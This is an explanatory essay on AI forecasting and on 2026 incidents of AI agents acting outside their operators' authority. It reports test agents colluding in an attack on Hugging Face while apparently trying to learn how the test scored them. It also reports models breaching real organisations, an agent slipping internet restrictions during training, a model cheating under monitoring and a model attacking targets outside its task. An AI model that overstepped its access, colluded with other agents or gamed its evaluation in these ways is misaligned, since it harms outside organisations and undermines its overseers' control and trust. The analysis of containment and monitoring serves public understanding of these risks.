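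AI Futures is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeover of research would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The two figures mean the predicted pace was about a third to a half too fast. That is a respectable result for a forecast that many people thought absurd, but it covers only the early, less dramatic part of the scenario.

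Their forecasts then shortened abruptly. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic based on 11 weeks inside the company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather have without any human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

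The study is hard to check because, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying that it could help competitors. Naam notes that some of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of it to higher spending and other inputs. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other kinds of spending could still have contributed. Anthropic's staff also estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If they are even roughly right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity at most doubled the pace of progress, so something else must be holding progress back.

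Forecasters have also underestimated how much AI research would speed up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Mowshowitz thinks AI Futures' forecast is now slightly too aggressive, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%.

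The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, gets much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), its median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and its median forecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey dates from April and May, before METR's study. It also defines AGI more strictly, as AI that beats 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The stricter definition explains some of the gap of 20 years or more, but probably not most of it, because AI Futures expects the remaining abilities to follow soon after AI takes over AI research. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

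These are all forecasts of ability, but a few people have forecast disaster directly. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody or something will overthrow the government. The magazine calls this view an outlier, even among people who worry about such risks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will lose control of its future in 2027. Operators may be wise to take these judgements seriously because they come from well-informed people, but nobody can grade them the way Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts until the deadlines pass.

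### The breaches of 2026

AI agents have acted outside their operators' authority in the real world. On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills began a three-day attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely attackers and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

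On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models.

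These cases can be read as evidence that the dispute about definitions has become a distraction. Agents broke into companies before anyone had agreed on what intelligence is or how much of it a system needs to escape. Anyone who put off securing a test environment until there was a rigorous definition would have acted too late.

The other reading is that the breaches were ordinary failures of containment. The agents were being tested on hacking, and in Anthropic's cases people had left access open by mistake. People ended the breaches once they found them. As far as the investigations show, no system established itself elsewhere and resisted attempts to shut it down.

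These readings are compatible, and the second describes what happened better. The breaches fit the definition of unauthorised actions more closely than that of loss of control, because people could stop the agents once they knew about them. But OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out that its agents were probably responsible, and people can't stop an agent they don't suspect. The cases also weaken the claim that today's systems are too far from dangerous ones for anyone to say anything useful, because they show that agents can already break into real companies and work together in large numbers. They don't show an agent staying free against determined opposition, which is also the part of an escape that AISI found hardest for models in its tests.

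OpenAI might have inferred from a time horizon that its agents could carry out a long attack, but not that they would attack a company nobody had asked them to attack, or that the test environment would fail to contain them.

### Trends in tendency and opportunity

If a horizon measures only ability, a forecast of loss of control also needs trends for the other two factors, and researchers have far less evidence about those. In 2025, METR assessed whether GPT-5 posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that automated monitoring caught GPT-5 cheating many times, although the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Later that year, METR (2025) announced that it aimed to begin tracking unintended behaviour systematically in 2026, whereas its series for ability goes back to models from 2019.

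The available figures point in different directions. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authority less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found the reverse in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. But AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra's greater skill could account for the whole difference even if both models tried equally often. Researchers would have to count attempts as well as successes to tell whether Astra was also more inclined to overstep.

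Tendency may also lack the smooth trend that ability has followed. Developers can change it deliberately from one model to the next, and a new training method could suddenly make it better or worse. Two models are far too few to show which is happening.

Opportunity is easier to count, and some of it is growing. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, up 62% in a month, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Agents there already launch and monitor training runs. More use doesn't necessarily mean more access, since a thousand agents in a sealed environment have less opportunity than one agent with an administrator's password. Companies can also reduce opportunity. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, growing faster after the Hugging Face breach.

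The models that METR studied at Anthropic were mostly unreleased, so the most capable systems may have their greatest opportunities to escape control inside the companies that build them, where few outsiders can observe them. An operator could still track its own trend by recording how many agents it runs, what each can access, and how long its staff take to trace a breach. In July 2026, OpenAI's staff took about a week to trace one.
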